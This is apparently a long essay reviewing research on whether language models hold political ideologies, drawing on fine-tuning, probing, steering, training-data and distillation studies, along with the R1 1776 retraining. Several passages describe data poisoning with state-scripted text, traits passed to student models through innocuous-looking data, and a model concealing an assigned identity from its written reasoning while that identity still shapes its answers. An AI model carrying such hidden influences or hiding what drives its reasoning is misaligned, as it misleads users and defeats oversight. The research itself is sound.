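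The nearest equivalent for a language model is *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on a small set of examples, and there the spillover between topics is large. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one of six topics, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). Training on one topic usually moved the others in the same direction. Right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science. Training Llama on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender brought its scores on economics and race close to −1. Their listed prompt for collecting answers asked for "a distinct political ideology", so these shifts are probably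 larger than ordinary users would see.

Newer experiments have found that training on less obviously political material can affect a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model, one trained to support coastal American sports teams and the other southern ones. On nine political questions, their ratings were more spread out than the original model's, and the centre sometimes moved. A wider spread could mean that training had disturbed the model, so it is weaker evidence of constraint than a shift towards one side.

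Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, provide stronger evidence. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. One copy learned free-market answers, another learned left-leaning answers to the same questions, and a third learned balanced ones. A judge model then scored all three from 0 to 1 on subjects absent from the training, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On average, the free-market copy moved 0.186 to the right of the original model and the left-leaning copy 0.168 to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

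Disturbance from training would not by itself move two copies in opposite directions according to the slant of their economics, though it could explain the questionnaire shifts that Kamal and colleagues found after training on neutral text.

The size of the effect varies a good deal, however. In Gemma 3, a smaller model, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning copy still shifted on all ten of their main categories, but the free-market copy shifted significantly on only two. Even the balanced copy ended up to the right of the original model, presumably because GPT-4.1 started to the left of balanced economics.

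### Does spillover amount to a belief system?

Coppock and Green's reasoning cannot establish that models have more dynamic constraint than congressional staff, because it supports a firm conclusion only when opinions on other subjects stay the same. If an article changes opinion on its own subject and nothing else, then the effect did not spread through a wider belief system. If several opinions change, the effect may have spread through a belief system, or the article may have changed each opinion directly. An article about rail funding is unlikely to mention school prayer, but fine-tuning adjusts numbers throughout the network that the model also uses for other subjects, so a direct effect on those subjects is much harder to rule out.

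Some of Graham and colleagues' results look more like association than political reasoning. They asked the trained models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or stir clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model picked the rightward option 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent for the copies taught free-market economics and about 41 per cent for the left-leaning copies. Free-market economics gives no reason to turn right at a fork, so the models seem to have moved towards things associated with the word "right". Some of the shift on crime or the environment could have the same cause.

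The free-market copy also became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views. Its score for extreme content on these prompts rose from 0.11 to 0.31, almost as high as the left-leaning copy's 0.37. A more coherent right-wing ideology should not make a model more likely to produce hard-left extremism, so training may have weakened the model's general caution as well as shifting its politics.

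Graham and colleagues at least partly favour a different explanation, in which the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. This would produce real connections between topics, since an economist who distrusts regulation often holds predictable views on carbon limits. But the connections would belong to the character, which training on a different set of 200 answers could replace. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the spillover to particular neurons that affect several political topics. The two explanations are compatible, because a character could depend on such neurons.

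Prompting a model may be a fairer comparison with people than training it, because reading an article is more like receiving new text in a conversation than like having one's brain retrained. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers as examples to follow. This reproduced most of the trained models' shift on economics but much less of their shift on other subjects, especially for the free-market answers. On this comparison, the gap between models and people is considerably smaller. An even closer comparison would be to give a model Coppock and Green's articles and then ask it their 16 questions.

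### The human standard

Most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. In *Uses & Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology*, Kalmoe (2018) analysed decades of US election surveys in which interviewers rated each respondent's political knowledge. The table shows two of his measures. Reliability is how much people's answers to several policy questions point the same way, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The other measure is the correlation between people's policy views and whether they call themselves liberal or conservative.

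| Political knowledge | Share of respondents | Reliability of policy views | Correlation with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Low | 20% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 34% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| High | 25% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 13% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Kalmoe concludes that only the best-informed 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have a coherent and stable ideology, or 38 per cent on a generous reading of the reliability figures. Party loyalty is much more widespread. It was about twice as stable as policy views over two years and predicted votes well even among the least informed.

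Not everyone accepts such a low figure for today's public. Abramowitz finds in *Peak Polarization?* that Americans' issue positions have become much more closely connected over the past half century, and that a single liberal–conservative dimension explains most of their policy preferences in a 2020 survey. Kalmoe's own data also suggest an increase, with the overall reliability of policy views at 0.64 across the whole period but 0.76 in 2016.

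Inconsistency is not always a sign of ignorance, either. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) paid self-described liberals and conservatives to say accurately what others in their camp expected them to support, and also asked for their own views. Most respondents knowingly disagreed with their camp on at least one issue. When the question about expectations came first, people's stated views moved closer to the group's position, so some of the constraint in human opinion comes from wanting to fit in. Very consistent opinions may therefore reflect harder thinking or just a stronger desire for approval.

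Some of the demands on models are too high. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent system to pass the ladder test almost every time, but they did not give the ladders to any people, whose choices between similar options are also unsteady. They want so much consistency because people need to predict what an autonomous system will do before they can trust it. That is a good practical reason to build more consistent models, but it does not show that a model with a 75 per cent pass rate has no values, unless we would say the same of a person with that score.

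Most people fail Converse's standard, and Kalmoe concludes that they have no ideology. We can apply the standard to models in the same way, provided we accept that "this model has no ideology" would also be true of most voters. The standard would be unfair only if we called an inconsistent voter a socialist because of a few answers but refused to call a model one when it gave the same answers.

Coppock and Green also ran an experiment that researchers could adapt for models. They found people who wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, and pointed out the conflict to a random half of them. Those who were told then favoured less spending across five other areas, from defence to foreign aid. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians' opinions fit together because critics point out their inconsistencies every day. A model might also make its answers more consistent after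 being told of a conflict, but it might only be agreeing with the user. A researcher could check by accusing it of an inconsistency that isn't there. If it revised its answers just as readily, it would be agreeing with the user rather than resolving a conflict.

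## Evidence from inside the network

A model may produce the same text whether it is revising its answers to remove a conflict between them or only agreeing with the user. Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can also study how it arrives at an answer. Most of this research is on models whose developers publish the weights, such as Llama, rather than on closed models such as ChatGPT.

### Probes and steering

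As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activity*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. A *probe* is a much simpler program that receives this activity, but not the text, and predicts something from it, such as the author's political party. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. In *steering*, researchers alter the activity while the model is writing and check whether its answers change.

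The simplest version of both methods starts with a subtraction:

v = (average activity on conservative texts) − (average activity on liberal texts)

A model with only two numbers per token might have activity that averages (5, 2) on conservative texts and (1, 4) on liberal ones, so v is (4, −2). To probe a new text with activity (4, 3), we multiply each number by the corresponding number in v and add the results, which gives 16 − 6 = 10. Conservative texts score 16 on average and liberal ones −4, so the halfway point is 6, and the new text is classified as conservative because its score is higher. To steer the model to the right, we could add half of v to its activity, changing (4, 3) to (6, 2).

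Many probes learn their direction from labelled examples instead, which can work much better. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The learned probe scored a Republican tweet higher than a Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the plain difference of averages. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64 per cent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable, but the activity seems to contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

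### Finding left and right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three small chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They prompted each model to generate a statement by each of 552 US politicians, comprising the president and the members of the 2019–21 Congress. They used probes to predict each politician's score on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), which political scientists calculate from politicians' votes.

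Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every attention head in each model. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers fitted the probes on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. In all three models, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was only about 0.15.

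The models could have memorised these scores, which are available online. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining them, to statements the models attributed to 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels, so the probes had detected something more general than a list of voting records.

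Steering along these directions also changed what the models wrote. On nine issues, including abortion and immigration, stronger steering to the right tended to produce more conservative essays. The correlation was 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Without steering, all three wrote essays that were liberal on average.

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B as it completed 150 unfinished sentences. When steered to the left, the model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective". When steered to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real congressman, though Tam could not trace the quotation. Even its advice on where to live changed, from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but its advice on home energy stayed much the same. Steering sometimes failed on political subjects too. When steered to the right,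 the model still argued against repealing Obamacare.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered the same model with the plain difference between the averages for 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. They first used probes to find the heads that best distinguished the two sets. The best probe was right 90 per cent of the time. They then added the difference to 256 heads while the model took the Political Compass Test, and its score moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. Directions derived from the English texts also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

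In the main experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues pushed each head's activity along the political direction by 25 times its usual variation. In Turkish, a push of this size to the left raised the average number of useless answers from 0.6 to 32.8 per test, so the score after the push rested on far fewer answers. The experiment shows that a strong enough push along this direction can change a model's answers, but ordinary activity, which varies much less, might have little effect.

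### Representing a side and taking it

A model can represent left and right clearly without being on either side because, as with redistribution, it needs the same representation to argue for either. Kim and colleagues prompted each model to speak for both Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing senator, and Rand Paul, a right-wing one. The correlation of 0.85 could therefore be the same for a left-wing model, a right-wing model and a model with no politics.

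Steering a model to the right doesn't show that the model is right-wing, because the same model can also be steered to the left. By that reasoning, it would be both right-wing and left-wing.

The model's own position on the partisan axis, when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone, is better evidence of an ideology. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 unfinished sentences. Before post-training, the model often wrote in the voice of the group named in the sentence. For example, it completed "The ACLU fights for" as if it were the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Afterwards, it described such groups from the outside and gave several perspectives on disputed policies. The spread of its scores on the partisan axis also fell by about 70 per cent.

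Nearly all the later scores fell on the Republican side, with an average of 0.17, even though the answers were balanced. This is more likely because zero on the scale isn't neutral than because the model is mildly Republican. Zero marks the boundary between two parties' tweets, and one of the 84 sentences that Tam scored against it was about cooking a steak. A probe can order texts well from left to right without having a meaningful centre, so internal measurements have the same problem with baselines as essays do.

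Tam suggests that the left-wing lean earlier research found in models may come from questionnaires that force them to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Röttger and colleagues' IssueBench experiments consistently took sides in essays, where they were free to be balanced.

### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The right-hand column below adapts the conditions to a political value, using support for redistribution as the example.

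| Condition | For a belief | For a political value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | No obvious counterpart |
| Coherence | It fits with rephrasings, negations and combinations of the same claims | The model doesn't favour both a wealth tax and having no wealth tax |
| Uniformity | The same method detects it in every subject | The same method detects it in housing, health and tax |
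| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it changes what the model recommends |

Accuracy is the hardest criterion to adapt to values. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs help to explain why models perform so well. To test it, they need facts that nobody seriously disputes, so they exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Values are harder to test because a researcher would have to decide whether redistribution is good, for example, before checking whether a model is right to favour it.

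One substitute is to label statements by the party that endorses them. An accurate probe would then detect what the parties think, which a model can know without agreeing with them. Another is to compare the probe with the model's clearest choices, such as budgets it divides the same way however we word the request. This is probably better, but it makes the internal method depend on behaviour from the start.

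Coherence also applies to political values, but less strictly, since someone can value both liberty and equality and feel torn about a particular tax. Testing a probe with negated sentences is still useful. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not" to the test of an earlier truth probe, its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. A political probe could fail in the same way if it responded to the words "gun control" regardless of whether the sentence supported the policy.

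Uniformity matters even more for an ideology than for a single belief, because an ideology covers many subjects. The successful transfers to news outlets and other languages are some evidence of uniformity. However, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports that steering directions from different languages remain disconnected unless researchers map them onto a shared one. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right axis can conflate separate concepts, and they probe several political dimensions instead.

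Removing a direction is a stricter test of whether a model uses it than adding to it, because removal only takes away what was already there. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model continued "Bernie Sanders represents" with a bland biography. But it still gave a conservative answer about Medicare for All and a left-leaning one about repealing Obamacare. Tam offers three possible reasons: the lean is spread throughout the weights, partisanship takes up more than one direction, or later layers restore the signal. If any of these is right, this direction is at most part of what the model uses.

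### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet conditions like these without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an *acceptance*, a claim that someone treats as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, an engineer may design a bridge for twice the traffic she expects. Her assumption guides her work, fits with her other assumptions and affects many parts of the design, just as a belief would. But she would drop it if someone asked her to bet on next year's traffic. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the practical stakes, so we have to vary the context to tell them apart.

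The same argument applies to values. While Tern works for the campaign group, its internal activity might look right-wing in every conversation about tax, whether it holds the party's values or is only following instructions.

Friedman and Duede also draw on neuroscience research into how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals. The researchers had been applying signals across the whole fish. After watching fish catch prey, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and when they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Friedman and Duede want observations of behaviour to guide studies of language models in the same way, using *severe* tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable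 utensils. After the models had read or debated at length, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

This is a convincing objection to inferring a model's values from its activity alone. It is weaker against combining the two kinds of evidence, which Friedman and Duede recommend in their reply to Goldstein and Levinstein's optimism about internal access.

### Separating a default leaning from a role

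Defenders of internal evidence can reply that it may distinguish a model's default leaning from a role it has adopted, even when the answers look identical. If a chatbot argues for lower taxes, a user can't tell from the text whether someone instructed it to in a hidden system prompt.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closest to supporting this reply. They gave Llama 3.1 8B no instructions, or told it to respond as a helpful assistant, a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, each built by averaging the differences in the model's internal activity between ten pairs of opposed words. With no instructions, words' positions on the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). The correlation was 0.21 for the helpful assistant. In the liberal role, words nearer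 "liberal" were also nearer "good" (0.75), while in the conservative role, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (0.79).

The model distinguished liberal from conservative in every condition, but which side it associated with "good" depended on the role. Associating one side with "good" is much closer to taking a side than distinguishing the two is. The model's associations also helped predict its behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, its ratings on others, such as good–bad, also changed. Each role's own pattern of associations predicted these changes better than the opposite role's pattern did.

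By default, the model showed almost no preference for the word "liberal", but it leaned towards liberal claims. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial true and false statements, with no role assigned to the model, and then applied them to disputed claims. When the model had no role, the probes classed most of the liberal claims as true. When it had a conservative role, they rated the typical liberal claim well below 50 per cent likely to be true. Part of the default lean may not be political, because the disputed topics included climate change, on which the evidence favours one side.

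But the roles in this experiment were explicit, and the model's answers alone could probably have separated them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT's default answers correlated at 0.96 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.12 with its answers as a Republican. That comparison needed no access to the network. Ordinary observation is less help in another case the paper reports. When researchers told a model to hide the political identity they had assigned it, its written reasoning never mentioned the identity, even though it still changed the model's answers.

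To support the reply, researchers would need pairs of matching answers, such as the same left-leaning paragraph on rent control, written once by default and once because of a hidden instruction. A probe would have to tell the two apart on issues and wordings absent from its training. It could succeed just by detecting the words "liberal Democrat" in the instruction, so the test should include prompts that mention the party without assigning a role, and prompts that assign a role without naming a party. Removing the signal the probe detects should then eliminate the lean that came from the instruction and leave the default lean in place. The reply would fail if removing the signal changed both leans equally, or if the probe worked only when the instruction named a party.

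## Experiments on training data and model descent

If a model shows a political lean without being assigned a role, the lean presumably comes from its training. People who trace a model's ideology to its training data may be making either of two claims. The *causal* claim is that the data produced the model's present disposition, for example that training on Reddit posts made it favour gun control. The *constitutive* claim is that a model has an ideology because of the data it came from, whatever it now says. On that view, a model trained on socialist pamphlets is socialist even if later training makes it give free-market answers to every question.

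The constitutive claim commits a form of the genetic fallacy. If communists raised a woman who now campaigns for a conservative party, we wouldn't call her a communist. Some properties do depend on origin. A sparkling wine is champagne only if it comes from Champagne, because the word partly indicates where a wine comes from. But people who call a chatbot left-wing usually want to tell others what to expect from it. If two developers started from different data and happened to end up with identical weights, their models would behave the same way in any conversation, so a warning about one would apply equally to the other.

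The claim is more reasonable if it refers to a present property of the model, such as a lean in its answers or a tendency to return to old positions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses when researchers question it repeatedly. On a definition like this, training data can cause an ideology but cannot constitute one, and experiments can show whether it does cause one.

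### Adding partisan text

To test the causal claim, researchers can train copies of one model on different political text and compare the results. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They collected six similarly sized sets of text from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources on Reddit and in the news, and continued each model's pretraining on each set. The models' Political Compass scores generally moved in the direction of the text's leaning. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. But most of the shifts were much smaller, and neither more text nor longer training pushed the scores to the ends of the scale.

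The scores alone are weak evidence, since Kamal and colleagues found that neutral text can shift them too. Feng and colleagues' next experiment did not depend on the quiz. They trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false political claims, using the same examples for each. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored 89.9 and 89.8 out of 100, and the two right-leaning ones 88.8 and 88.0. On hate speech against Christians, the version trained on right-leaning news scored 89.6, against about 87.7 for the other three. The left-leaning versions were also stricter about false claims from right-leaning media, and the right-leaning versions were stricter about those from left-leaning media. These gaps are small, but they show that partisan text affected the models' performance on tasks that did not ask for their opinions.

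Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran a stronger version of this experiment on a more recent model, Llama 2 13B. They gave copies of it extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the central government had scripted and directed newspapers to publish
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
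- a random sample of Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues then gave each copy ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on the matched articles described its political system as a hybrid.

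The matched articles make this good causal evidence because they covered the same subjects in the same period as the scripted ones. The extra effect of the scripted articles therefore probably comes from how the government's script describes events, rather than from exposure to Chinese news about those subjects. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less clear. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would other models. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

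Waight and colleagues found that about 1.64 per cent of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, shared long passages with scripted articles or with articles from an official study app. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of them.

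Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete some phrases typical of this material, which suggests that it was in their training data. On the constitutive claim, ChatGPT would then be partly a Communist Party model in every language. Under the causal claim, we can ask where the influence appears. When research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent. This comparison can't separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese text, but the result is consistent with the Llama experiment.

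### Counting the politics in a training set

Most developers do not publish their training data, but a few do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training set | Model | Stage | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
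|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 | Pretraining | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 | Late pretraining | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | Pretraining | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia | Pretraining | 2.6 |
| Sample answers | OLMo 3 | Post-training | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3 | Post-training | 4.5 |

On average, only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents leaned left or right. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles when Ceron and colleagues checked it against human labels.

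They then compared the data with the finished models on eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. They scored each training set's stance on a policy as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

so 60 documents in favour and 20 against would give +0.5. For the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, each in 72 versions. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its data was 0.88. It was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3 before post-training.

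This supports the causal claim less strongly than it seems to, because each correlation rests on only eight policies and the pretraining sets closely resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. OLMo 3 would therefore probably match Falcon's data almost as well as its own. We would expect this result if models absorb the lean of their data, but it shows little about what happens when the data lean another way. Ceron and colleagues accept that they found an association, not a cause.

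*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, between an earlier OLMo model's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. It reports no significant correlation, but one of the two post-training sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only ten.

### Before and after post-training

Another way to locate the source of a lean is to test a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, and then the assistant built from it. Aldahoul and colleagues put 46 policy questions from a US election survey to three such pairs. All three assistants scored around −2.75, on a scale where people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged about −3.1. The Qwen 2.5 assistant was 3.4 points to the left of its base model and the Falcon 3 assistant was 2.9 points to the left. The difference for Llama 3.1 was only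 1.0 because its base model already leaned left. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, also found that assistants were further left than base models. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, report the same tendency, but rely partly on the models' own explanations of their answers, which may be plausible without being accurate.

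These results seem to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 had much the same political direction before post-training. This may be partly because base models are bad at following instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model because it always chose whichever option came first. The three they kept gave mostly the same answers when the options changed places, so they were not choosing by position alone. But their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative, as we would also expect from a model that understood the questions poorly. Faulborn and colleagues' measure has a similar problem, since a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite scores as neutral. Some of the lean measured after post-training may therefore have already been present in the base model.

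It can also make a model less likely to take sides. In a test based on politicians' social media posts, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that neutral answers rose from 3 to 22 per cent in Gemma 3, from 0 to 11 per cent in Llama 3.1 and from 5 to 16 per cent in Qwen 2.5. An assistant could therefore take sides less often than its base model but lean further left when it does.

To find out what post-training can create, researchers need to keep the base model fixed and change only the later data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of sample answers: WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains artificial tasks and answers. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of answering neutrally on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the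 first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The models' leanings resembled those of their training data, as 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Post-training can change more than style, even when the data are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not politics. The next stage, in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others, had little effect on the models' stances with two standard datasets. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed mainly in tone or length. When they made pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common training method shifted the models' stances substantially, while another hardly changed them.

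### Changing the mixture

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the political balance of the data directly. They took 200 survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers differ, and reworded some of them to make training examples. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with one party's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They then scored each trained model as

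Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

Suppose 70 per cent of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model then gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its score is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2. Liu and colleagues found amplification in all three of their models and with all five sequences of training methods. On questions that the training did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. Predicting a model's score therefore requires knowing how the developer used the training data as well as its political balance.

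Some of these experiments also give the best argument for paying attention to lineage. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in several stages, so that models with similar scores had different histories. They then told each model to ignore its earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. The table covers models trained in two stages that ended up roughly balanced between the parties.

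| Preference after the first stage | Answers that switched sides |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 58% |
| Republican | 7% |
| Democratic | 5% |

A model's history predicted how easily a user could change its answers, but its current score did not. This susceptibility is a property of the current model, and we can detect it without knowing the history by putting the model under pressure. Resistance to pressure is not necessarily a sign of firm political values, since a model whose first training examples disagreed with each other may give way just because it is less certain of its answers.

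### Inheriting traits from other models

The neutral answers in WildChat came from ChatGPT, so the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat were partly descended from ChatGPT. Developers often train one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. This practice, called *distillation*, complicates the search for political content in training data.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. A researcher might instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trains only on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. Sometimes the student still becomes obsessed with cats, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns. In Cloud and colleagues'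 experiments, the trait passed when the teacher and student shared a base model. The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may be less common in models whose developers train all the weights.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with political preferences, and across model families. They trained pairs of Llama teacher models, one to side with Democrats and the other with Republicans, and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics. Student models trained on the Democratic teacher's answers sided with Democrats more than students of the Republican teacher did. This happened with every test and every student, including small Qwen and OLMo models.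 The same method transferred preferences linked to education and religion. Transfer was weakest to the Qwen student.

A shared base model mattered in Cloud and colleagues' experiment but not in Liu and colleagues', and the reason is not obvious. Worked answers to test questions may carry more traces of the teacher, such as its habits of wording or its mistakes, than bare numbers do. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, and without LoRA, would help settle the question.

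Reading the training data is not enough to judge a model's lineage. An auditor could check every line of a training set written by another model, find only arithmetic, and correctly report that it contained no politics, yet the student model trained on it could still acquire a political lean. Knowing which model wrote the data would give the auditor a reason to look for a lean, but it wouldn't prove that the student had one, because inherited traits can also fade. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a Llama model trained on artificial texts about compassion for animals. Further training on general helpfulness weakened that compassion, while further training on coding preserved it.

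### R1 and R1 1776

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. eWeek reported that R1 often refused to answer or gave a pro-China response on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The American search company Perplexity wanted to use R1's reasoning abilities, so it trained the model further and released the result in February as R1 1776, named after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. According to the *R1 1776* page in the tool directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts for the retraining.

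Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's documentation, says the new version is unbiased and reasons as well as the old one. To check that it would discuss sensitive subjects, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade the questions or give sanitised answers. This is a reasonable test of censorship, but a model that answers every question about Tiananmen Square frankly can still lean left or right on tax. R1's earlier training could also lead the new version to describe the Chinese government too favourably without evading any questions.

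If the constitutive claim is right, R1 1776 has at least two ideologies. DeepSeek did most of the training, which suggests that the model follows the Communist Party line. Perplexity did the last part, specifically to remove that line, which suggests something closer to American liberalism. We could count the largest share of the training or the most recent, but the idea of lineage gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice is harder still for some of DeepSeek's smaller models, which it built by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on answers from R1, a Chinese one.

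The causal claim avoids this problem because several causes can affect one model. To measure the effect of Perplexity's retraining, researchers can compare R1 with R1 1776 on the same questions, in Chinese and English, including questions about China outside the 300 topics. They can also retrain another copy of R1 on a similar amount of unrelated text. If that copy became just as frank, the content of Perplexity's data would not explain the change. To look for traces of DeepSeek's training, they can check whether R1 1776 returns to R1's answers under pressure or after a little further training.

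Outsiders cannot easily test what DeepSeek's original data contributed, because they would need the data and would have to retrain the model without parts of it. The same is true of ChatGPT and most other commercial models. Someone who knows only that R1 1776 descends from a Chinese model has good reason to test its answers about China, but cannot predict what those answers will be.

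## What developers intended, and whether the model shows it

Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's training data, but they can often read what its developer wanted the model to be like. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, including on politics, and the Chinese and US governments have also issued rules. A critic who calls a model left-wing or right-wing because of such aims has to explain how they became properties of the model.

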